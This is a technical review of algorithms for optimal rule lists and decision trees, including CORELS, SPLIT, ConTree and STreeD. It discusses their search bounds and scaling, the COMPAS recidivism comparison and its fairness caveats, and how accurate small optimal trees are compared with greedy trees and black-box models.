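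*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) describes CORELS, which finds the list with the lowest regularised objective. The objective penalises the number of rules before the final "else". Each rule predicts the majority class among the people it catches, so CORELS only has to choose the conditions and their order.

CORELS uses branch and bound. It starts with no rules and adds one at a time, and the series of rules built so far is called a prefix. A prefix's errors are permanent, because later rules never apply to people it has already classified. This gives a lower bound for every list that begins with the prefix:

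bound = (the prefix's errors ÷ *n*) + λ × (rules in the prefix)

The bound is calculated as if the rest of the list will classify everyone else correctly. Any longer list has at least one more rule, and each rule adds λ to the objective, so the longer list's objective is at least the bound plus λ.

In an example with 100 people and λ = 0.01, a two-rule prefix that has made 12 errors has a lower bound of 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14. The best complete list so far has an objective value of 0.15. Adding a third rule raises the prefix's bound to at least 0.15, so no extension can beat the best list, and CORELS drops them all. If the pool contains 122 rules, this removes 120 lists with three rules, 14,280 with four, and many longer ones.

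CORELS still has to score the two-rule list itself, with an "else" for everyone left over. If the "else" makes no errors, the list scores 0.14 and becomes the new best. But CORELS also counts unavoidable errors, as GOSDT does. If there is even one among the people left over, the two-rule list also scores at least 0.15, and no list that starts with these two rules can beat the current best.

The symmetry bound applies to prefixes that contain the same rules in different orders. Suppose rule A predicts arrest for people aged 18–20, and rule B predicts no arrest for people with no prior offences. Eight people match both rules, and two of them are later arrested. The list gets six of the eight wrong with A first and two wrong with B first. If the rules make six other errors in either order, the totals are 12 errors with A first and 8 with B first. Both orders leave the same people for the rest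 of the list, so any ending adds the same errors and rules to both. CORELS can therefore discard the prefix with A first and every list that begins with it.

For lists of up to five rules from a pool of 100, symmetry alone cuts the number of prefixes from about 9.1 billion to 390 million. The same argument applies to prefixes made of different rules if they catch the same people. Angelino and colleagues proved this more general bound but had not found an efficient way to use it.

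Three data structures support the search:

- A prefix tree, or trie, has a rule at each node, so each path from the top is a prefix. Every node stores its prefix's bound, and CORELS gets the bound for a longer prefix by adding λ and the new rule's share of errors.
- A queue holds the prefixes that CORELS has yet to extend. It can put the lowest bound first.
- A map records the best order found so far for each set of rules. When CORELS finds a better order, it deletes the old prefix from the trie, along with all its extensions.

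Angelino and colleagues measured how much each bound contributed by removing it and running the search again. They used records of reoffending in Broward County and records of police stops in New York, where the task was to predict whether officers would find a weapon on someone they frisked. The average times are in minutes:

| Version of CORELS | Reoffending | Police stops |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.0 | 1.1 |
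| Without the one-more-rule bound | 12.3 | 1.7 |
| Without the symmetry map | 9.1 | over 73 |
| Without the unavoidable-errors bound | over 130 | 4 |

Which bound matters most seems to depend on the data. In both cases, CORELS found the best list within about a second and spent the rest of the time proving that no other list was better. On the reoffending data, it examined about 28 million prefixes, whereas checking all 5 × 10²⁰ lists of up to ten rules from the same pool would take about 21 million years.

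The penalty λ greatly affects the running time. On the police data, a λ of 0.04 gave a two-rule list in 0.6 seconds, while a λ of 0.0025 gave lists of six to ten rules and took about 27 minutes. Angelino and colleagues also expect CORELS to struggle when many relevant features are highly correlated, which makes it hard to exclude large parts of the search.

### The recidivism list and COMPAS

The reoffending data came from ProPublica and covered 6,907 people who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. Angelino and colleagues wanted to predict who would be charged with a new crime within two years. They divided the records into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine.

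With λ = 0.005, CORELS usually found the three-rule list that Rudin prints, except that the second age bracket was 21–22 instead of 21–23. In three of the ten runs, it added a rule for people aged 23–25 with two or three priors.

The lists were correct for 66.5% of the test cases on average. COMPAS was correct for 66.0%, counting a score of 5 or more out of 10 as a prediction of reoffending. Accuracy varied by about two percentage points between test sets, so this is a tie. (Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been correct about 54% of the time.) The other algorithms tested, including random forests, did about equally well. When Angelino and colleagues allowed only age and prior offences, CORELS found the same two-rule list in all ten runs, again with accuracy similar to that of COMPAS:

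1. If the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
2. Else if the person is under 25 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Else predict no new charge.

One objection is that the comparison favored CORELS, which learned from the outcomes of other people in the same county and the same years, whereas COMPAS scored these people before anyone knew what they would do. COMPAS's owner, equivant, raised a similar point in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, objecting that a 2018 study by Dressel and Farid had no independent validation sample. Dressel and Farid had matched COMPAS with a formula based on age and prior convictions. Angelino and colleagues cite their result as confirmation of their own, but both studies used ProPublica's data, so Dressel and Farid's result cannot rule out this advantage.

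equivant also denied that COMPAS uses 137 inputs to predict risk, saying that most of them record a person's needs and do not enter the risk score. If that is right, it weakens the argument that the long questionnaire makes risk scores prone to error. Outsiders cannot check, because the formula is secret. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reply to such secrecy with an argument about procedure: a transparent model is fairer in one respect because defendants and the public can examine how it calculates a score.

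The data may also be faulty. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reports an important error in the datasets that ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years. Faulty records would distort the accuracy figures for both CORELS and COMPAS, but only CORELS could adapt to them in training.

Equal accuracy does not make either model fair. Both wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white defendants, and both missed a larger share of white reoffenders than of Black reoffenders. CORELS did not use race even when it was available. Angelino and colleagues suggest that age and criminal history could explain the gap, since Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and averaged 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. Rudin, Wang and Coker found that a model using age alone was as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's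 measure. They see this as a problem with the measure, but one could equally conclude that leaving race out of a model does not prevent unequal treatment.

In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues object to using such data as a benchmark without accounting for the complexities of criminal justice. Angelino and colleagues present their lists as illustrations and do not recommend them for use in court. They warn against basing policy on the lists because the models are not causal and do not weigh false alarms against missed cases. The comparison is still useful as a challenge to COMPAS, because its secret formula was no more accurate on these records, at this cut-off, than three rules that anyone can check.

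### Sampling instead of proving

Bayesian rule lists, which Letham and colleagues published in 2015, use probabilities instead of a proof. The algorithm starts with a prior probability for each list, usually higher for short ones, and updates it according to how well the list fits the data. It then takes a random walk from list to list by making small changes, and spends more time on the more probable lists.

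Given unlimited time, the walk would visit lists in proportion to their probability. After an ordinary run, nobody can tell whether the best list it visited is optimal, or how far from optimal it is. Angelino and colleagues note that these walks are less likely to get stuck when searching lists than when searching trees, because lists are fewer and simpler. In the recidivism test, a faster Bayesian method by Yang and colleagues was about as accurate as CORELS. CORELS's proof established that no list in the pool had a lower objective, but it did not improve the predictions in that test.

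Another approach is to sample the data, rather than the lists, and search for the best list on that sample. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) describes one such algorithm, SamRuLe, published by Pellegrina and Vandin in 2024. SamRuLe guarantees how close its list is to the one it would have learned from all the data. It gives up exact optimality to handle larger datasets. Sampling the data does not reduce the number of candidate rules, though, so the number of possible orders can still be a problem.

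### Putting the highest risks first

In a falling rule list, the estimated risk must decrease from each rule to the next, so a doctor reading from the top finds the highest-risk patients first. CORELS does not enforce this order, and adding it to the search is difficult.

CORELS's basic limits on how few people a rule may catch do not hold for falling rule lists. Angelino and colleagues prove these limits by deleting a rule and showing that the shorter list would be better if the rule caught too few people. In a falling list, the deleted rule's people move on to later rules and change those rules' risks. The risks may then no longer be in falling order, in which case the shorter list is not a permitted alternative.

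Wang and Rudin introduced falling rule lists in 2015 and used Bayesian sampling to find them. In 2018, Chen and Rudin published a more efficient algorithm that builds lists by choosing at random among mined rules that satisfy a set of bounds. It returns the best list it finds in a fixed number of attempts. Both methods guarantee the falling order, but Babbar, Boner and colleagues point out in *Falling Trees* (2026) that neither guarantees the best possible list.

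Babbar and colleagues extend the idea to trees. If a question leads to a leaf with a risk of 60% on one side and to further questions on the other, no leaf on that other side may exceed 60%. They minimise the share of errors plus a penalty μ for every question that leads to two further questions. A tree with no such question is a rule list with one condition per rule, so a higher μ favours lists over trees with more branching. Separate limits on depth and on the number of people per leaf keep the tree small.

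The GRAVITree algorithm uses dynamic programming, but it cannot treat the two branches as independent. It first solves the branch with the higher average risk. If the best solution there is a leaf, it compares keeping that leaf, which limits the risks in the other branch, with using the best subtree that has at least one question, which avoids that limit.

The constraint also speeds up the search. If a group's average risk is above the limit, any tree for that group will have at least one leaf above it too, so GRAVITree can reject the question that produced the group.

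GRAVITree needs no mined rules, because it combines conditions as it grows the tree. Its guarantee covers only trees built from yes-or-no features within the chosen limits on depth and leaf size. In Babbar and colleagues' own tests, falling trees matched or outperformed falling rule lists and often needed fewer questions to classify high-risk cases.

### Building the rules during the search

CORELS adds a penalty of λ for each rule, however many conditions it contains. "More than three priors" receives the same penalty as "aged 21–22 with two or three priors", although the longer rule takes more work to read and apply. *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* counts literals, the individual conditions in the rules, so the longer rule counts as larger. Its formula includes the choice of conditions, so the solver can build the rules itself instead of taking them from a pool. The method proves the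 smallest size by this measure, but it is slower on large datasets, as are SAT solvers for trees.

Differentiable rule learners don't search over separate candidates. A neural network learns by making small changes to its numbers, but a rule such as "over 50" switches abruptly from false to true. These learners replace the switch with a gradual change, which they make sharper during training. At first, the rule might be half true at 50. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez describe two that produce rule lists. NeuRules learns the thresholds, the combinations of conditions and the order of the rules together. RL-Net is a neural network with a fixed layer that lets a rule apply only if no earlier rule has. The user doesn't need to mine rules first, but gets no proof that the final list is close to the best.

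The results so far are also discouraging. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez generated rules at random and learned only a weight for each, and this was more accurate than any published differentiable rule learner they tested. They used this finding to design FLARE, which beat the other rule learners in their tests by 7.7 to 12.4 points on macro-F1, a 100-point measure of classification quality, averaged over 42 datasets.

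But FLARE is not a rule list, because a reader has to add up points from all the rules instead of stopping at the first one that applies. Each rule adds or subtracts points according to how true it is, and FLARE predicts the class with the most points. In one of the paper's examples, the prediction for a 27-year-old adds up points from more than 30 rules, with "age is young" counting as 92% true.

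## How far does the search scale to large data, numerical features and constraints?

Rudin and colleagues asked in 2021 whether an algorithm could find optimal trees on large datasets as fast as CART finds ordinary ones. As of late 2026, algorithms can come close if the user does not need a proof of optimality. On numerical features, exact methods have become much faster but rarely get past a depth of four. Researchers now also have a precise test for which constraints an efficient tree search can handle.

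### Exact at the top, greedy at the bottom

SPLIT, which Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, limits the slow, exhaustive search to the top of the tree. The user sets a total depth, such as five, and a lookahead depth, such as two. SPLIT uses GOSDT's branch and bound to search every combination of questions down to the lookahead depth. Below that, a greedy method completes each branch, and SPLIT evaluates the branch by the objective of its greedy subtree.

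Once SPLIT has chosen the top levels of the tree, it can improve the lower levels by running an exact search on each group of points below the top ones. It must rescale λ for each group. In a group with a quarter of the data, each error is four times as large a share of the group as of the whole dataset, so λ must also be four times as large.

With a lookahead depth of one, SPLIT finds a tree that makes no errors on the XOR dataset, where a purely greedy method put the misleading feature *x*₃ at the root. SPLIT tries *x*₁ at the root, and the greedy step below it then picks *x*₂.

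SPLIT with a lookahead depth of one fails on a slightly harder dataset. Suppose the label is 1 when an odd number of three features are 1, and a fourth feature matches the label for 75% of the points with each combination of those three. Let the depth limit be three and λ be 0.02. If SPLIT puts one of the three useful features at the root, the greedy step is left with an XOR problem and splits on the fourth feature. SPLIT therefore does best by putting the fourth feature at the root, which gives an error of 0.25 and a penalty of 0.04 for two leaves, for an objective of 0.29. Repair doesn't help, because the two remaining levels are too few to test all three useful features. The optimal tree has eight leaves, no errors and an objective of 0.16, and SPLIT finds it with a lookahead depth of two.

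Greedy choices usually do less harm near the leaves, because a bad question there affects only a few data points, while one at the root affects them all. There are also fewer later questions to prepare for, and none after the last one. To check this, Babbar and colleagues listed near-optimal trees for six datasets and found that, in general, the deeper a question was, the more often it matched the greedy choice.

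For a tree of depth five, the worst-case time for exact search grows with the fifth power of the number of features, while SPLIT's grows with the cube if it uses a lookahead depth of two. With 100 features, this makes SPLIT's worst-case time about 10,000 times shorter, ignoring constants.

LicketySPLIT chooses the best first question on the assumption that all later questions will be chosen greedily, then repeats the process on each branch. With *n* points, *k* features and a depth of *d*, its running time is at most proportional to *n* × *k*² × *d*². This is polynomial, although CART's running time grows only linearly with the number of features.

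Babbar and colleagues tested both algorithms on nine datasets of 2,643 to 581,012 rows, each reduced to between 39 and 99 yes-or-no features. One task was to predict bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from 17,379 hourly records. With low penalties and a depth limit of five, GOSDT took about 1,000 seconds, SPLIT about 10 and LicketySPLIT about one. With high penalties, the best trees were tiny and all three took about a second. The objectives of SPLIT's trees stayed close to the optimum, and those of LicketySPLIT's trees came within as little as 0.001 of it, equivalent to one extra error per 1,000 rows.

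SPLIT's training objective is never worse than that of a fully greedy tree built under the same limits. Babbar and colleagues prove that, on some data, SPLIT can be almost perfectly accurate while a greedy tree does little better than chance. But the three-feature example shows that SPLIT can also end up far from the optimum.

GOSDT is also a slow baseline. In *Optimal Decision Trees* (2026), van der Linden timed four exact algorithms on 23 datasets at a depth of four. GOSDT took 62 times as long as MurTree on average, even though GOSDT had a λ of 0.01 to help it prune and MurTree had no penalty. So at this depth, users can get much of the speed-up over GOSDT and still have a proof of optimality. SPLIT's advantage is clearer for deeper trees. Babbar and colleagues left GOSDT and MurTree out of their depth-six tests because both took much longer.

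### Guesses from a larger model

In 2022, McTavish and colleagues proposed using a large, accurate ensemble of trees to guide the search for a small tree. The ensemble helps choose thresholds. Babbar and colleagues use an ensemble of one-question trees. The algorithm collects all their thresholds, ranks them by importance and removes the least important, as long as the ensemble's performance does not drop. This leaves tens of yes-or-no features instead of thousands.

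The search can also use the ensemble to guess lower bounds on error. If the ensemble misclassifies 12 points in some group, a small tree will probably misclassify at least 12, so the search uses 12 as the lower bound for any subtree on that group and prunes accordingly. This is faster than proving a bound, but if the guess is too high, the search may discard the best tree.

Babbar and colleagues tested the guessed thresholds on samples of 2,000 rows from four datasets. Using every possible threshold gave 3,000 to 5,000 features, while guessing gave 40 to 60. SPLIT and LicketySPLIT reached almost the same training objectives with either set of features, and ran orders of magnitude faster with the guessed thresholds. The test used a λ of 0.01, which allows only small trees. Guessing might worsen the objective more for larger trees, because they have more thresholds to get right.

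### Searching the most promising branch first

DL8.5 and MurTree finish one branch before starting the next. *Branches* (Chaouki, Read and Bifet, 2025) instead starts from the root at every step and follows the choices that currently look best. It keeps a separate ranking of the possible questions at each point in the tree, ordered by their lower bounds. Like GOSDT, it updates the larger problems whenever a subproblem's bounds improve. It needs no depth limit and can use questions with more than two answers.

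Chaouki and colleagues prove that Branches finds an optimal tree and report that it is more efficient than earlier methods. Van der Linden's tests do not support the efficiency claim for shallow trees on yes-or-no features. With a penalty λ of 0.01, Branches took 174 times as long as MurTree on average. On a dataset of 20,000 images of letters, Branches took 162 seconds with the penalty and ran out of memory without it, while MurTree took 16 seconds. Van der Linden attributes such problems to weak lower bounds, which leave the algorithm with too many open subproblems to store.

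His tests limited trees to a depth of four and used only questions with two answers, so Branches had little chance to benefit from its main advantages. Demirović, MurTree's first author, co-supervised the dissertation.

Published timings often conflict because the algorithms are not solving the same problem. Lin and colleagues found GOSDT faster than DL8.5, while van der Linden found the opposite. He points out that Lin and colleagues set GOSDT's λ to 1/2^*d* to try to match DL8.5's depth limit of *d*, but this produced much smaller trees, which are easier to find. By the time of his tests, DL8.5 had also gained a fast method for the last two levels of the tree.

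### Why numerical features are harder

Preserving every threshold makes even a small dataset hard to search. Heredia Galleguillos, Chumpitaz-Flores and Hua (2025), in *RS-ORT*, give the example of a dataset on concrete with 1,030 rows and eight numerical features. A full tree of depth two has three questions, so there are 8³ ways to choose the features. The root has up to 1,029 thresholds. If it divides the rows evenly, each of the other two questions has 514. The number of possible trees is therefore at most

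8³ × 1,029 × 514² ≈ 139 billion

Numerical features enlarge the search when each threshold is treated as a separate yes-or-no feature. There are 8,000 possible trees of depth two with 20 such features, but 125 billion with 5,000. MurTree's shortcut for the last two levels also becomes impractical, because it stores counts for every pair of features, and 5,000 thresholds give about 12.5 million pairs.

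Quant-BnB (Mazumder et al., 2022) avoids binarisation by first searching only a few thresholds for each feature, spaced so that similar numbers of points fall between them. The best tree with these thresholds gives an upper bound, and the results also give lower bounds for the intervals between thresholds. Quant-BnB discards intervals that cannot contain a better threshold and divides the rest more finely until the bounds meet. It is exact, but its inventors advise against using it beyond a depth of three, and even trees of that depth can take several hours.

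### How ConTree skips thresholds

ConTree (Brita, van der Linden and Demirović, 2025) uses dynamic programming on the original numerical values. Neighbouring thresholds divide the data in almost the same way, so ConTree, like MurTree, can apply the bound for similar groups.

Suppose the best tree so far makes 30 errors, and the best tree with "over 50?" at the root makes 42. Changing the threshold removes at most one error for each person it moves to the other branch, so ConTree can skip every threshold that moves 12 people or fewer. ConTree has already sorted the values, so it counts the people moved with a single subtraction.

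ConTree can also rule out a whole interval of thresholds at once. Suppose it has already tried thresholds of 40 and 60. The people aged 40 or under account for at least 18 errors, and those over 60 for at least 15. Any threshold between 40 and 60 puts all of the first group on one side and all of the second on the other, so it leads to at least 33 errors and cannot improve on 30.

On 16 datasets at depth two, the interval rule alone removed 99.6% of the calls to ConTree's method for the last two levels. That method scans the sorted values, updating its counts one point at a time, so it does not need MurTree's large table of pairs. On the largest dataset, with 196,045 training rows and three features, ConTree took 0.1 seconds and Quant-BnB took 3 seconds. OCT, a mixed-integer formulation, did not finish on any of the 16 datasets within four hours.

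ConTree can find optimal trees of depth four on medium-sized datasets in reasonable time. With the same size limit, its trees were on average 0.7% more accurate on test data than optimal trees built from coarsely binarised features. This modest gain fits Babbar and colleagues' finding that using a few well-chosen thresholds loses little accuracy.

ConTree partly answers the survey's question about choosing features, thresholds and shape together. It chooses features and thresholds jointly, but it minimises errors with no penalty for extra leaves, so only the depth limit controls the size of the tree.

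### Stopping before the proof

A user who stops ConTree early may get a poor tree, because the algorithm fully optimizes the left branch before it starts on the right. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen, 2026) introduces CA-ConTree, which changes the order of the search. CA-ConTree ranks the features and thresholds at each point by the score a greedy method would use. It first builds a tree from the top-ranked choices, with the last two levels solved exactly. It then allows one departure from the feature ranking, then one from the threshold ranking, then two in total, and so on. Given enough time, it tries everything and finds the optimal tree.

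Kiossou and colleagues gave each algorithm ten minutes per dataset. On a dataset of dried beans at depth six, ConTree did not finish, and its tree was 58.2% accurate on test data, compared with 89.7% for the greedy C4.5 and 90.8% for CA-ConTree. CA-ConTree was best or nearly best on most of the 16 datasets, but C4.5 did better on some, such as a dataset of rice grains, where it was 91.5% accurate and CA-ConTree was 90.0% accurate. They still recommend ConTree for proving that a shallow tree is optimal.

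Much larger datasets require giving up the proof of optimality. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (Zou, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes MHABR, which is similar to LicketySPLIT but uses numerical features directly. It searches for the root question that works best with CART trees below it, then repeats the search at each node further down. It skips neighbouring thresholds much as ConTree does. This is safe at depth two, where CART solves the last level exactly, but may miss the best threshold in deeper trees. On the 42 small datasets where Quant-BnB could find the optimum at depth three, MHABR's training accuracy averaged 0.58 percentage points below the optimum.

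For the largest datasets, Zou and colleagues used a lighter version of MHABR that samples the rows and stops sooner. On 60.8 million rows at depth eight, this version took 2 hours and 13 minutes and reached 85.4% test accuracy, while CART took five minutes and reached 80.3%. On another dataset of five million rows, MHABR took almost 23 hours to gain about half a percentage point over CART, which took 76 seconds. A tree of depth eight can have up to 256 leaves, which is too many to count as sparse.

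### Which constraints fit the search

Dynamic programming needs the two branches to be independent, and some constraints, such as the falling order of risks, link them. Van der Linden calls an objective or constraint separable if the search can still solve the branches independently, and he proves that three conditions are both necessary and sufficient:

- The cost of a question or leaf depends only on that choice, the points that reach it and the questions above it.
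- Replacing a subtree with a better one always improves the whole tree.
- If a subtree breaks a constraint, no tree that contains it can be an optimal solution.

A minimum leaf size meets the third condition, because a leaf with too few patients is too small regardless of the rest of the tree. The cost of medical tests meets the first condition, even when two tests share a blood sample and the second is therefore cheaper, because the search tracks which tests came earlier on the path.

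The survey's example of a hospital that wants to classify urgent patients with few questions also fits. The modeller can add a penalty of, say, 0.1 errors for each question an urgent patient reaches. A question that 30 urgent patients reach adds 3 errors to the objective, regardless of what happens in the other branch.

Fairness between groups is harder. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and the approval rates may differ by at most five percentage points. The search has found two possible subtrees for each branch:

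| Subtree | Errors | Approvals for A minus approvals for B |
|---|---|---|
| Left 1 | 4 | +10 |
| Left 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Right 1 | 3 | +2 |
| Right 2 | 5 | −8 |

Choosing the subtree with the fewest errors on each side gives a difference of 12 points, which exceeds the limit. The best permitted tree combines Left 1 with Right 2, for nine errors and a difference of two points. Both of these subtrees exceed the limit by themselves, so the search must not reject them early.

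The search can solve this by keeping, for each branch, the subtree with the fewest errors at every possible difference in approvals. It checks the limit only after combining the two branches, which makes the problem separable. STreeD, van der Linden's general algorithm, keeps every candidate that no other candidate beats and tries all the pairs. It can therefore handle group fairness and F-score, which do not meet the older requirement that the objective be additive.

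The search can still be slow when a constraint is separable. With 200 candidates on each side, it must consider 40,000 pairs at a single question. A limit on the number of different features in the whole tree could be worse. This limit is separable if the search records which features each subtree uses, but with 50 features and a limit of five, there are about 2.4 million possible sets to track.

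Van der Linden tested STreeD on five kinds of task, including fairness and choosing medical treatments, and found that it scaled far better than general-purpose solvers. But STreeD needs yes-or-no features, and ConTree handles numerical features only when minimising errors. Someone who wants a tree with both exact thresholds and a fairness limit may still need a general-purpose solver, which restricts them to small problems.

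The table compares the methods that aim mainly for accuracy. The hardware and time limits differed, so the times are only roughly comparable. Heredia Galleguillos and colleagues' own algorithm, RS-ORT, builds trees that predict numbers.

| Method | What it guarantees | Largest instance in these tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | training objective no worse than a greedy tree's | 581,012 rows, 41 yes-or-no features, depth 5 | about 10 seconds on 17,379 rows |
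| LicketySPLIT | polynomial running time | 581,012 rows, 41 yes-or-no features, depth 5 | about 1 second on 17,379 rows |
| Branches | optimal tree for the chosen λ | 20,000 rows, 112 yes-or-no features, depth 4 | 162 seconds |
| Quant-BnB | optimal tree, up to depth 3 | 196,045 rows, 3 numerical features, depth 2 | 3 seconds |
| ConTree | optimal tree for the chosen depth | 196,045 rows, 3 numerical features, depth 2 | 0.1 seconds |
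| CA-ConTree | optimal tree if it runs to the end | 196,045 rows, 3 numerical features, depth 6 | 10-minute limit |
| RS-ORT | optimal tree within a chosen tolerance | 2 million rows, numerical features | 4 hours |
| MHABR | optimal tree at depth 2 only | 60.8 million rows, 8 numerical features, depth 8 | 2 hours 13 minutes |

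## Do small optimal trees predict as well as greedy trees and black boxes?

Under the same depth limit, optimal trees are on average 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than greedy trees on new data. A small optimal tree predicts about as well as a large black box on some datasets and clearly worse on others.

### Optimal and greedy trees under the same depth limit

A tree that makes the fewest possible errors on the training data may still predict new cases badly. Dietterich argued in 1995 that an exhaustive search is more likely than a greedy one to overfit by finding small patterns that arose by chance.

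Later experiments gave conflicting results. In 2017, Bertsimas and Dunn reported that optimal trees beat CART by 1 to 2 points on test data, while Zharmagambetov and colleagues found in 2021 that CART often won. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) traces the conflict mainly to the depth limit. Bertsimas and Dunn gave both methods the same limit. Zharmagambetov and colleagues let CART grow to a depth of 30 but ran GOSDT with such a high λ that its trees averaged no more than 3.4 leaves on any dataset.

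Van der Linden and colleagues then ran their own comparison of optimal trees and CART on 109 public datasets, each with two classes and between 250 and 100,000 rows. They gave both methods the same yes-or-no features and tuned the size of each tree on the training data alone. Optimal trees were more accurate than CART by 1.3 points at a depth of three, 1.6 at four and 1.7 at five. Without a depth limit, CART was marginally more accurate than optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were five times as large. Optimal trees also had significantly lower error averaged over every size from one to sixteen leaves.

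These averages can mislead someone with a single dataset. When the researchers switched to balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, optimal trees of depth five led by a mean of 0.9 points, yet CART had the better average rank. Optimal trees were far ahead on a few datasets, while CART led by a few points on a larger number. The researchers develop optimal-tree algorithms, and they chose datasets with at most 50 features so that exact search would finish. Their results may not carry over to datasets with more features.

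Demirović and colleagues tested on 84 datasets whether MurTree's better fit to training data also improves its predictions on test data. When MurTree had the same depth and number of questions as CART's tree, it fitted the training data better, but the two methods did about equally well on test data. MurTree did consistently better on test data only when the researchers tuned its size freely, up to a depth of four.

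That lead probably overstates MurTree's advantage, because the researchers picked each method's settings by their accuracy on the test data. They chose from 20 combinations of depth and size for MurTree and from four for CART. The best of 20 noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of four, even if the methods are equally good. The figures of 1.3 to 1.7 points don't have this problem.

A gap this small is consistent with Hu and colleagues' finding that greedy trees are often close to optimal. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez conclude from this that better search algorithms are unlikely to beat greedy ones consistently.

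### Why a greedy method cannot aim at accuracy

Part of the optimal trees' advantage comes from what they optimise. Suppose 20 of 100 patients relapse, so a single leaf that predicts "no relapse" makes 20 errors. A question splits the patients into two groups of 50, one with no relapses and one with all 20. Both leaves still predict "no relapse", so there are still 20 errors. A greedy method that counted errors would score this question as no improvement, even though the question isolates a group that a second question might separate.

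CART therefore uses a substitute such as Gini impurity, which measures how mixed a group is. For a group of *n* points in which a share *p* belongs to one class, it is

*n* × (1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)²)

The 100 patients have an impurity of 32. The question splits them into two groups with impurities of 0 and 24, so the total falls to 24, which counts as progress under this method.

An exact search doesn't need this hint, because it evaluates the second question before scoring the first. Van der Linden and colleagues found that optimal trees were significantly less accurate on test data when they minimised Gini impurity instead of errors. For goals other than accuracy, greedy methods may have no good substitute measure for choosing splits. In 2010, Kamiran and colleagues tried several splitting rules meant to make greedy trees fairer between groups, and none brought a significant improvement.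 An exact method such as STreeD can optimise the goal directly.

### Tuning, sample size and noise

Dietterich's worry is justified for optimal trees whose size hasn't been tuned. Van der Linden and colleagues found that, on small samples, untuned optimal trees did worse on test data than CART trees of the same depth. Tuning reversed this result, though tuning mattered less as the sample grew. Tuning the depth, the number of questions, λ or the minimum leaf size led to similar accuracy, but tuning the depth or the leaf size produced larger trees.

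In 2023, Costa and Pedreira suggested that the gap between greedy and optimal trees would shrink with more data. To test this, van der Linden and colleagues generated data from random trees with eight leaves. With more than 1,000 training points, optimal trees and CART without a depth limit both reached 100% test accuracy, but CART used 11 leaves. CART with a depth limit levelled off at 98% because extra data no longer changed its greedy choices.

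On real data, when CART's tree size was not limited, more training rows made its trees more accurate but much larger. With 10,000 training rows from the Electricity dataset, CART needed over a hundred leaves to match the accuracy of an optimal tree with eight leaves. On the largest samples, CART's trees had up to tens of thousands of nodes and could be more accurate than the optimal trees, which were limited to a depth of three.

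Tuned optimal trees also stayed ahead of CART when the researchers corrupted the features or flipped some of the labels in the artificial data. CART with no size limit did better when the true boundary between the classes was a sloping line and there was little noise. A tree can only approximate such a line with many small steps, so a strict size limit reduces accuracy there.

### The most probable tree

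Sullivan, Tiwari and Thrun (2023), in *MAPTree*, question whether the tree with the fewest training errors should be called "optimal", and look instead for the tree that is most probable given the data. Before seeing any data, they set the probability of asking a question at depth *d* to 0.95 ÷ √(1 + *d*), which is 95% at the root and 47.5% three levels down. They divide this probability equally among the available questions, so with 40 features each root question gets about 2.4%. A question has to improve the fit enough to make up for its low prior probability.

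MAPTree searches for the tree with the best combination of prior probability and fit. Unlike the random walks used for Bayesian rule lists, it can prove that it has found the best tree, and it did so on 5 of 16 real datasets. Sullivan and colleagues report that on all 16, MAPTree was either more accurate than rivals such as CART, DL8.5 and GOSDT, or about as accurate with smaller trees.

Van der Linden and colleagues object that the comparison was unfair because MAPTree had no depth limit while other methods, including CART, did. Sullivan and colleagues also averaged each setting's results over all the datasets instead of tuning the other methods for each dataset. When van der Linden and colleagues built optimal trees using MAPTree's formula for scoring leaves, the trees did not significantly beat CART across sizes, whereas trees that minimised errors did. This test was only partial because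 it left out MAPTree's prior over trees. A stronger argument for MAPTree may be that it needs no tuning, whereas optimal trees do.

### Small trees against black boxes

A random forest combines the votes of many trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data. Demirović and colleagues compared tuned forests of 10 to 100 trees with single optimal trees of depth four or less. The single tree was about as accurate as the forest on roughly half of the 84 datasets and less accurate on the rest.

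Rule learners look worse on a broader set of problems. Gradient-boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, are usually among the most accurate models for tabular data. On 42 datasets, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez found that boosted trees beat the rule learner FLARE by only 1.0 to 1.1 points of macro-F1. If we add FLARE's lead over the other rule learners, those learners trail boosted trees by roughly 9 to 13 points.

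This probably overstates the gap for a well-tuned optimal tree. Macro-F1 counts rare classes as much as common ones, and FLARE's training gives rare classes extra weight, which a method that minimises total errors does not. Some of the 42 datasets also have as many as 11 classes. A tree needs at least one leaf for every class it can predict, so a tree with eight leaves can predict at most eight classes.

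FLARE adds up points from many short rules and comes close to boosted trees, which suggests that much of the loss in accuracy comes from letting a single rule decide each case. It was less successful on networks of linked items, where it fell behind neural networks designed for such data on two datasets, Cora and Citeseer, and was competitive on two others.

Neither of the large studies of optimal trees includes neural networks or tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many tables before being given the user's data. The studies therefore cannot show how far small trees trail the strongest tabular models of 2025 and 2026.

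### Is there a general trade-off?

Rudin calls it a myth that a model must give up accuracy to be interpretable. Her 2018 paper argues that for structured data with meaningful features, simple and complex classifiers often perform about equally well after good preprocessing. The tie between CORELS and COMPAS supports this claim. So do the random forest results, although the forest predicted better on half of the 84 datasets.

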